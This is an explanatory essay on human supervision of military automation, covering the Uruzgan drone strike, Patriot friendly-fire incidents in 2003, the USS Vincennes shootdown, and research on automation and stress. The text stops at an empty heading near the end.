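The special forces team and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police had landed near the village of Khod at about 3 a.m. to look for a bomb factory. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), they soon intercepted messages calling on Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. Just before 5 a.m., the gunship found the vehicles five or six kilometres away, and the air controller immediately called them "bad". At 05:12, three minutes after the Predator crew first saw one of the vehicles, he said they needed to destroy all the vehicles and everyone associated with them.

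Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes the most important messages about children, which came half an hour later. At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The drone's camera operator didn't believe children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. At 05:38 the analysts reported two children. The pilot told the air controller about "two possible children", along with a possible rifle. Three minutes later, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported the potential use of human shields without consulting the analysts.

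Around 07:30 the pilot passed on a fuller count of 21 men of military age, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed they were about 12, and the pilot answered "early teens". The analysts then revised their own count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

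So the crew weakened the first reports, but the analysts also became less definite. The analysts had missed the women completely, although one survivor said that men and women had got out together to pray. Even if the crew had relayed every report perfectly, the ground commander would have had a badly wrong picture. The exact wording of the chat is uncertain because the public file does not contain the full log. An intelligence sergeant read the messages aloud to the investigators, and none of the early ones contained the word "possible", but he later insisted that every such report before the strike had been only a possible sighting.

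Another warning never reached the troops on the ground. By 07:10 the vehicles had turned west, and the analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the soldiers. The coordinator at Creech replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot had told the air controller much the same two minutes earlier, but did not pass on the analysts' firmer view.

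At Kandahar, an officer three weeks into the job kept watch overnight while the three most senior officers slept. After 8 a.m. a military lawyer reviewed the case, noted that the vehicles were 12.8 kilometres from the soldiers and advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. The staff agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so troops could search them.

The ground commander did not know about this plan. To reach him, Kandahar would probably have had to send a chat message to the drone crew, have the pilot radio the air controller, and wait for the commander to switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, the commander had become convinced that the vehicles were completing an encirclement, and he cleared the first helicopters to attack. He said he had told Kandahar beforehand. An officer there said they would have stopped the strike if he had. The available log ends too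 early to show who is right.

The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were present. The two command posts then took 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties, according to *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

The number of deaths remains uncertain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 people killed and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports at least 15 deaths, and Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) gives a range of 15 to 23. The Army made 23 compensation payments for deaths, which suggests it accepted the higher figure.

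### Overload, expectation or poor communication?

The strike is hard to blame on too much data, because the Predator crew followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours and the analysts reported a child within the first half-hour. The officer on duty at Kandahar usually monitored eight to ten operations, but this was the main one that night, and by his own account he just watched what happened. He had time to look, but he lacked experience and too few of his senior colleagues were awake.

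Overload probably did some harm at Creech, where the crew had to follow several vehicles, talk on the radio and deal with chat messages, which can interrupt a decision. But the crew still had time to argue about messages they disliked. The US Air Force's (2010) summary of the investigation's findings listed problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, but not the volume of data.

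Expectation explains more. The air controller had decided that the vehicles were hostile before anyone had a good look at them. After that, almost anything the passengers did seemed to confirm it:

- When the crew saw no weapons, they assumed that the men had hidden them.
- When the passengers stopped to pray, the camera operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban.
- When the vehicles turned away from Khod, they seemed to be outflanking the soldiers.

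The crew needed less evidence to report a rifle than to report a child, which in signal detection theory means they had a looser criterion for rifles. The analysts had their own reasons for caution. The lead analyst, who worked for a contractor, told investigators that she had to be completely comfortable with any assessment she made because the Air Force could complain to her employer.

McHale put much of the blame on the Predator crew and concluded that a desire to use force had skewed their reports. One of his investigators counted 13 passages in which the crew had altered the analysts' assessments. The crew's squadron commander replied that the air controller had been eager to attack from the start. Gregory thinks both were partly right, and the timeline supports him. The controller called for the vehicles' destruction within minutes of the crew's arrival, and the crew then filtered out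 much of the evidence against attacking.

Poor communication made these expectations harder to correct. The analysts could not talk directly to the air controller. If they had, he would have heard "two children" without the qualifier and been told that the vehicles seemed to be leaving. He might still have dismissed both reports. The lawyer's advice was stronger because it included a distance and an alternative to the strike. A direct line from Kandahar to the ground commander might well have saved the passengers.

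More video would not have helped much either. At Bagram, the special forces commander for Afghanistan watched the same pictures, believed the vehicles were approaching Khod and pressed Kandahar for a strike. He had not looked at a map, and he had missed an icon in the corner of the video that showed which way the vehicles were heading. They were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the gunship found them and about 15 when the helicopters fired.

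### From watching to checking

Analysts can't watch everything, so armed forces have turned to software that picks out what deserves a look. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Millard, Menthe and colleagues, 2013) examines tools for finding and tracking people and vehicles in live and recorded video. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video.

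Such software scans every frame and marks what it recognises, and the analyst decides whether each alert is correct. The time this saves depends largely on the number of false alerts. Suppose 1,000 hours of video contain ten mortars and an analyst needs 30 seconds to check an alert. The table shows a hypothetical detector at three settings.

| False alerts per hour of video | Mortars flagged | Time spent checking | Alerts that are real |
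|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 of 10 | 5 hours | 1 in 87 |
| 6 | 9 of 10 | 50 hours | 1 in 668 |
| 60 | 10 of 10 | 500 hours | 1 in 6,001 |

Even at the last setting, checking the alerts takes half as long as having one person watch everything. But people miss a larger share of real targets when those targets are rare, so an analyst who checks 60,000 alerts, only ten of them real, might well dismiss some of the ten.

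At the first setting, the detector misses three mortars, and probably nobody will find them because nobody is watching the rest of the video. Anything the software was not designed to find will probably also go unnoticed. The analysts in Florida were looking for weapons and also noticed children. If they had only been checking a weapon detector's alerts, they might never have looked at the part of the picture where the children were.

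To find out whether a detector helps, an armed force would have to give analysts the same video with and without it, and compare the hours they spend and the objects they miss. Measuring only the detector's accuracy is not enough, because an analyst can reject a correct alert or accept a false one.

In Uruzgan, the report of children became a report of "possible" children on its way to the ground. Software might have sent an alert about a child to Kandahar, Bagram and the drone crew at the same moment, which would have kept the pilot from softening it. But a crew that dismissed trained analysts could have dismissed a software alert too. The software might also have labelled a warm spot in the back of a truck as a weapon. If the display showed only the label, viewers would not know that the software had given it a probability of, say, 60%.

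### One pilot and up to eight drones

The US Air Force now plans to have fighter pilots direct drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, while flying their own aircraft. Two designs are in production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril, and the service wants at least 500 of the drones by 2032. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). The pilot gave the drone "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*), so did not have to steer it.

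The drones' sensors may be harder to manage than their flight paths. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned a conference that the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. He said mental load was already overwhelming operators. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

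*Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, provides an estimate that supports the bottom of that range. It uses a computer model of a pilot who flies a fighter and commands drones. The model assigns each task a duration and a level of demand, then adds up the demands of overlapping tasks. It predicted that a pilot could command up to three drones against four enemy aircraft with an acceptable workload if the drones handled enough of the work themselves.

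This is a prediction for one scenario, not a measurement of pilots in flight, and it doesn't show how often a pilot would approve an attack on the wrong aircraft. But one finding fits what happened in Uruzgan. Workload peaked when the pilot had a lot of communication to handle, and Andrews concluded that communication might suffer or be delayed during air combat. A warning that a target is wrong could then arrive late or not at all.

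Simulators are a good place to test this before lives depend on it. Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Cropsey wants the service to make its mistakes there first, and that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall considers simulations and exercises key to building operators' trust in the drones. Those exercises should include drones that misidentify targets, since pilots also need to learn when not to trust the drones.

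Cropsey proposes to handle the volume of data by making the pilot's decisions as intuitive as using a phone, which is complex inside but simple to operate. In Uruzgan, a single Predator kept a crew of three and a team of analysts busy, but a fighter pilot may have to follow several drones alone. Software will therefore have to simplify the drones' reports by combining them before the pilot sees them.

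But the most valuable information that night in Uruzgan was that the analysts and the crew disagreed. A single icon that merges several drones' reports could hide a similar disagreement, just as a group label can hide the one drone following a bus. The display should mark such disagreements, even though this gives the pilot one more thing to check during a fight.

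## Can someone who has only been watching take over when the automation fails?

When a fighter pilot's drones give conflicting assessments of a target, the pilot has to resolve the conflict, perhaps after an hour without having to intervene. People who watch automation instead of doing the task tend to lose both their awareness of the situation and the skills they need to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

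To take over, the supervisor has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out, and each step takes time. The table gives invented times, in seconds, for two operators who have to stop a mistaken attack. One has been identifying tracks throughout the watch, while the other has left this to the computer.

| Step | Has been identifying tracks | Has only been watching |
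|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 8 |
| Understand | 6 | 25 |
| Choose | 3 | 8 |
| Act | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **43** |

Both operators stop the attack if the veto period is one minute. Only the first stops it if the period is 15 seconds, and neither does if it is 10 seconds. Each takes two seconds to press the button, so testing the abort switch alone would not show that they can run out of time.

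### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why watching is poor preparation for taking over. She wrote mainly about computer-controlled industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations that nobody had worked out how to program. The operator therefore kept the hardest part of the job but lost the routine work that used to provide practice.

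Some of the lost skill is physical. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The operator then has a hard time telling whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy control.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also need to try things and see the results to learn how a process behaves. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

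An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer hasn't had that preparation and must act on very little information.

If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator also can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. In air defence, that might mean asking whether an enemy missile would plausibly appear on a route that friendly aircraft use to return home.

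Bainbridge's point about losing physical skill matters less for weapons supervision than for a chemical plant or a cockpit, because stopping an attack takes little manual skill. Her point about losing knowledge still applies, because the operator has to know how the weapon can fail and what is happening in the sky.

### What happens in experiments when automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the program fail. Lower situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information. If so, keeping supervisors awake and watching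 the screen is not enough to prepare them to take over, because they can pay attention and still be passive.

Endsley and Kaber then asked which parts of a task people need to keep doing themselves. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task in which the computer could help with monitoring, generating options, choosing one or carrying it out. While the automation worked, the computer helped most by carrying out the actions. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

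*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment closer to weapons use. A computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled weapon release. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the pilot controlled weapon release than under full automation. This supports requiring a person to approve each attack, though quick responses on a monitoring task don't show that people would have rejected a wrong target.

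Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which is higher when the computer does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it lowered situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the computer selected actions as well as analysing information.

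Both of Patriot's modes are past that point, because the computer proposes an attack even when the crew has to approve it. An armed force that measured only routine performance would see the benefits of automation but not this drawback.

### Do these results apply to real crews?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that designers should derive principles from studies of realistic work, not from a general model. They were responding to David Kaber, Endsley's former co-author, who had pointed out that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also describes the early findings as mixed.

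Christopher Wickens, who had worked on the pooled analysis, replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could deal with some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

The critics are probably right that nobody should use an average from 18 experiments to decide how much of an air defence system to automate. Real crews have training and colleagues, which may help them recover, but they also face failures that no experimenter designed. The model isn't needed to support the more modest claim that people who have been passive take longer to take over. A good test would put trained crews in a realistic weapons simulator and make the automation fail without warning. The closest thing to that on the public record is what happened to Patriot crews in 2003.

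### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired.

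The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment almost certainly had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

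The ministry says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, says they had less than ten seconds. The two may have started counting at different points. A minute would have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, but in ten seconds the crew could have done little more than decide whether to believe the symbol.

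The crew might have avoided shooting down the Tornado if they had doubted the computer's classification enough to hold fire. The British inquiry concluded that the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and taught them little about the weapons Iraq actually had or how to spot false alarms. Waiting could also have killed them if the classification had been right.

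According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves, so they mistakenly approved an attack rather than failing to veto one. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The crew did the job as the Army had defined it and still did not catch the computer's error.

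### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April a Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newest missile uses its own seeker as it approaches the target, and this one homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

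Hawley believes the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. In either case, the director had lost track of the weapon's mode as well as of what was in the sky. Commanders had added the standby arrangement to give people more control, but it meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a somewhat different account from US Central Command, in which one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre. The command centre made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. Each report made the people at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both of them everyone believed there was a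 missile when there was none. Agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile if they used the same kind of radar and software in the same interference.

A later Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crew probably never knew they were shooting at an aircraft. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

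### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

The Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the war at 18% of engagements. This is correct if one counts only US units, since two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft and the other nine were against ballistic missiles. In his 2017 account, Hawley loosely calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which could suggest there were 11 real missiles.

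A crew may launch several interceptors at one target, so the number of missiles fired may also differ from the number of engagements. UPI (2003) reported that the Army had launched 24 Patriot missiles by 9 April.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put the number of friendly flights at 41,000, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft in every 20,500 flights. The chance of misidentifying any one friendly aircraft was tiny, but mistakes were still a large share of Patriot's engagements because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile it engaged. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been only 2% of engagements.

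Eleven engagements are also too few to predict the rate in another war, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The 18% describes what happened in Iraq, but it doesn't measure how often Patriot or its crews make mistakes in general.

### What the crews had practised

Patriot crews became supervisors, but the Army did not prepare them for that role. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, the Army relied more on automatic mode and reduced crews' training and experience. Trainers drilled crews in fixed routines, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry concluded that this training was too limited for such a lethal weapon.

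According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing that July reported that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". This is close to what Bainbridge predicted. But many of the soldiers of 2003 had probably never learned those skills properly, so a refresher course would not have been enough.

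Government Executive reports that, according to the briefing, exercises and tests in the region before the war had shown that electronic identification worked for too few aircraft. Tests had also shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley writes that the Army assumed operators would make up for these problems but never tested whether they could.

The shoot-downs also had causes other than the out-of-the-loop problem. Working identification equipment would have saved the Tornado, whatever state the Patriot crew was in. The Defense Science Board listed poor identification and weak links between air defence systems ahead of Patriot's largely automatic operation. However, the crews were supposed to catch those failures.

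### What the Army changed

The most immediate change came after the second shoot-down, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews launched no more missiles in that war, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley thought the restriction impractical because there is often too little time to ask for permission. According to the Army's own history of the campaign, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one short-range Iraqi rocket.

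The Army also gave battalion headquarters satellite radios and improved the software that classifies and identifies tracks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Trainers added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks accepting that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change.

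In a 2006 test of new software, crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common. By 2017 training was not much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the expected sequence.

The 2006 test also included a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centres of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to run an engagement. A larger team can still make mistakes. On 22 December 2024 one of those cruisers, USS Gettysburg, fired on two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but nobody died.

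### Giving work back to the operator

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process manually for a short period each shift. Adaptive automation develops this idea by moving tasks between the person and the computer during the work. The system can move tasks on a fixed schedule, when the operator asks, or when it detects that the operator is overloaded or performing badly. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes periods of manual control as a way to improve people's monitoring once the automation is running again.

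Patriot crews cannot practise on real attacks, but they could practise identifying ordinary air traffic. For ten minutes each hour, a console could hide the computer's classification of each aircraft until the operator had entered their own. The crews of 2003 would have had plenty to practise on, with 41,000 friendly flights. Operators would stay familiar with normal traffic and discover some of the computer's typical errors. The computer would have to keep scanning for missiles in the background, and commanders would need to check that the exercise did not distract crews from real threats.

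Adaptive automation becomes riskier when the computer decides when to shift tasks to or from the operator. If it takes over tasks during a raid because the operator is overloaded, the operator becomes less aware of the situation when a wrong attack is most likely. If it returns tasks because the operator seems inattentive, the operator suddenly has more to do and is unprepared for it. People must also keep track of who is responsible for what after every switch, and the F/A-18 pilot died after one officer lost track of one mode setting. Clearly announced changes scheduled for quiet periods look safer than automatic changes during combat.

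### Training people to doubt the machine

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long people took to qualify for Patriot and similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
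| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

The longer periods, of two or three years, include work in the unit or control centre as well as classroom training. The comparison doesn't show that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim to know how long training should be. But according to the research they cite, entry-level expertise takes at least about two years of full-time practice, and the US crews had far less than that.

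More time would help only if crews spent it on the right things. Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching operators where the automation is reliable and where it isn't, so that their trust depends on the situation. A Patriot crew might learn to accept the computer's judgement when it classifies a target in open airspace as a ballistic missile, but to question it when it classifies one near a friendly air base as an anti-radiation missile. Experiments cited by Hawley and colleagues suggest people can manage imperfect automation if someone tells them beforehand how it tends to fail.

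Trainers can't train crews on specific faults that nobody has discovered. They can put surprises into simulations, but once a surprise becomes standard, crews may learn to recognise only that case. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing problems. She also observed that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators have the fewest chances to learn on the job. An armed force that buys automation to save on personnel may then have to spend more on training the operators it keeps.

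Longer training also conflicts with short postings. In a three-year posting, an officer who qualifies after eight months serves 28 months as a qualified supervisor, while one who qualifies after 31 months serves only five. An armed force that wants expert supervisors would have to keep them in the role for much longer, and Hawley found that the Army's routine personnel practices still prevented this in 2017.

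Training cannot make a ten-second takeover dependable. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, and said that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Air defence has no automatic response that is always safe, because holding fire may let a missile through. Commanders can reduce the need for sudden takeovers by reserving automatic mode for heavy missile attacks and giving returning aircraft a corridor where Patriot is not allowed to fire.

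## What do danger and time pressure do to a supervisor's judgement?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them. Psychologists call the response to an immediate threat acute stress. Unlike the strain that builds up over months of night shifts, it can affect even a rested, alert supervisor, and it tends to occur just when they have to make a decision.

### Narrower attention, quicker answers

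In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that arousal reduces the range of cues people use, starting with those least central to the task. Losing those cues can improve performance if they were only distractions, but as arousal rises further, people also lose cues they need. During a raid, an operator might first stop noticing the chat window, which would help, and then stop checking where a track came from.

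In 1987, Giora Keinan had 101 undergraduates solve decision problems on a computer, with some of the students under threat of an electric shock. They all had time to examine every option because there was no time limit, but the stressed students were more likely to answer before considering all the options and looked through them less systematically. These patterns were related to how often people answered correctly. It made no difference whether the students could control the source of stress.

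Stress can also make people slower to drop what they have learned. Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes an experiment in which pictures that had been safe began to come with shocks. Stressed participants adjusted less to the change than a control group. Stress might therefore make a supervisor even slower to adjust when a weapon that had been reliable starts making mistakes.

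In 2016 Grant Shields and colleagues pooled experiments on acute stress. On average, stress impaired working memory and the ability to switch between tasks or rules. It also made people worse at ignoring distractions, but somewhat better at holding back a physical response. The effects were modest and varied between groups of people. Laboratory stress is also mild, because researchers cannot ethically make volunteers fear for their lives.

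People respond to the same pressure in different ways. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from a threat state, in which the demands seem too great. This is a reason to train crews under realistic pressure, because a crew that has coped with a simulated raid may be more confident in a real one.

Textbooks often draw the relationship between stress and performance as an inverted U, with performance best at moderate stress. The curve goes back to 1908, when Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to teach mice to choose between two boxes. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks worked better when the boxes were easy to tell apart. The experiment measured only how fast a few mice learned, so it is weak evidence for a general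 law about how people make decisions.

*Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) tested for a similar pattern among executives at 263 manufacturing companies. Only one of four measures of careful decision-making, the number of alternatives considered, showed a curve, and it was weak. The inverted U is also hard to disprove, because almost any result fits somewhere on it. Boredom and panic can both harm a supervisor's work, but nobody can use the curve to calculate the ideal amount of stress.

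### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The captain had to turn a key to fire, so Aegis was not operating as an autonomous weapon, but he depended on a computer and a team of operators to know what was in the sky. The official investigation, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), reconstructed the episode from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

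The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired at its helicopter. It opened fire on them at 09:43 local time and, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, fired almost 100 rounds and sank two boats. When one of its two guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear and heeled over sharply.

The airliner took off in the middle of this, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

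- **09:47.** The ship's radar detects an aircraft 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship.
- **09:50.** An operator reports a military identification code that the US Navy associates with Iranian F-14 fighters.
- **09:51.** The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees, but says to warn it first.
- **09:52.** The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Captain Will Rogers holds fire.
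- **09:53.** Crew members report that the aircraft is descending, and Rogers decides to fire.
- **09:54.** Two missiles hit the airliner.

Rogers had known about the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. The crew warned the aircraft repeatedly and took its silence as a sign of hostility, but some of the warnings went out on a military frequency and were addressed to an "Iranian fighter". The airliner's pilots were making a routine report to air traffic control at about the time the missiles reached them.

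The military code probably did not come from the airliner. The operator had pointed the identification equipment at the area around the airport, and its search area had to be moved by hand to follow the aircraft. In the unusual atmospheric conditions that day, the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system recorded only the airliner's own code, a different type. But the crew had labelled the track as an F-14, and the label appeared on the large screens.

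One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. An operator had also checked the airline schedule when the track first appeared, but the flight was late, so its position did not match the timetable.

### The climbing airliner

The most important error concerned altitude. Flight 655 kept climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. The table compares what the ship's computer recorded with what crew members later remembered seeing or hearing.

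| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Crew members' recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet | A report that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet; 6,000 to 7,000 feet |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet; 7,000 feet |

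Some of the lower figures may come from the seconds after impact, when the wreck was falling through those altitudes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rogers and his air-warfare officer both said they had heard about a descent before the launch.

The large screens made the error hard to catch. They showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to select its track and compare successive numbers on a small console readout. Rogers did not usually read his own, because he thought his operators were better at it. The air-warfare officer did not look at the readout directly in front of him. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

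Most of the reports came from one petty officer, who feared that the captain and his advisers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats. He repeated the range and altitude whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. Three others supported his claim, but the investigators could not determine whether they had reached it independently.

Rogers decided to wait when the aircraft was 20 miles away. It was covering just over six miles a minute, so waiting gave the crew about another minute and a half to find the mistake. Checking the right number would have taken a few seconds. But more false reports came in during the extra time, and they made the case for firing look stronger.

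### How much of this was stress?

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject or distort information that doesn't fit. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought this, along with fatigue and combat stress, was the most reasonable explanation for the petty officer's reports. The explanation fits the research on narrowed attention and hasty choices. But the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody had measured stress on the ship.

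Another possible explanation, based on the timeline, is that someone read the wrong aircraft's data. The computer first gave the airliner the track number 4474 and then changed it to 4131. A minute or two before the launch, one operator looked up 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the computer never recorded it above 385 before the missiles hit. If someone did read the wrong data, part of the fault lay in how the system numbered its tracks, and a calm operator might have made the same error.

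The frigate USS Sides provides a rough comparison. Its crew tracked the same aircraft, and some identified it as a civilian flight. The captain judged it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not fighting the gunboats, so its crew had more attention to spare. Their judgement was also easier because the airliner's course would take it past them.

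The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since an unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship in combat and there was no time left. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist seems more likely to be right, because Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away and still held fire. But by ten miles the ship was running out of time to defend itself, so nobody can be sure.

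Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. Automation bias therefore can't explain the disaster. The computer had the right altitude, but people passed a wrong one to the captain. Even if everyone had read the display correctly, the crew would still have had to judge whether the track was an airliner, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft.

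The error also spread beyond the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving, was flying at over 500 miles per hour and was outside its air corridor. The investigation contradicted all three claims.

### Better displays and harder training

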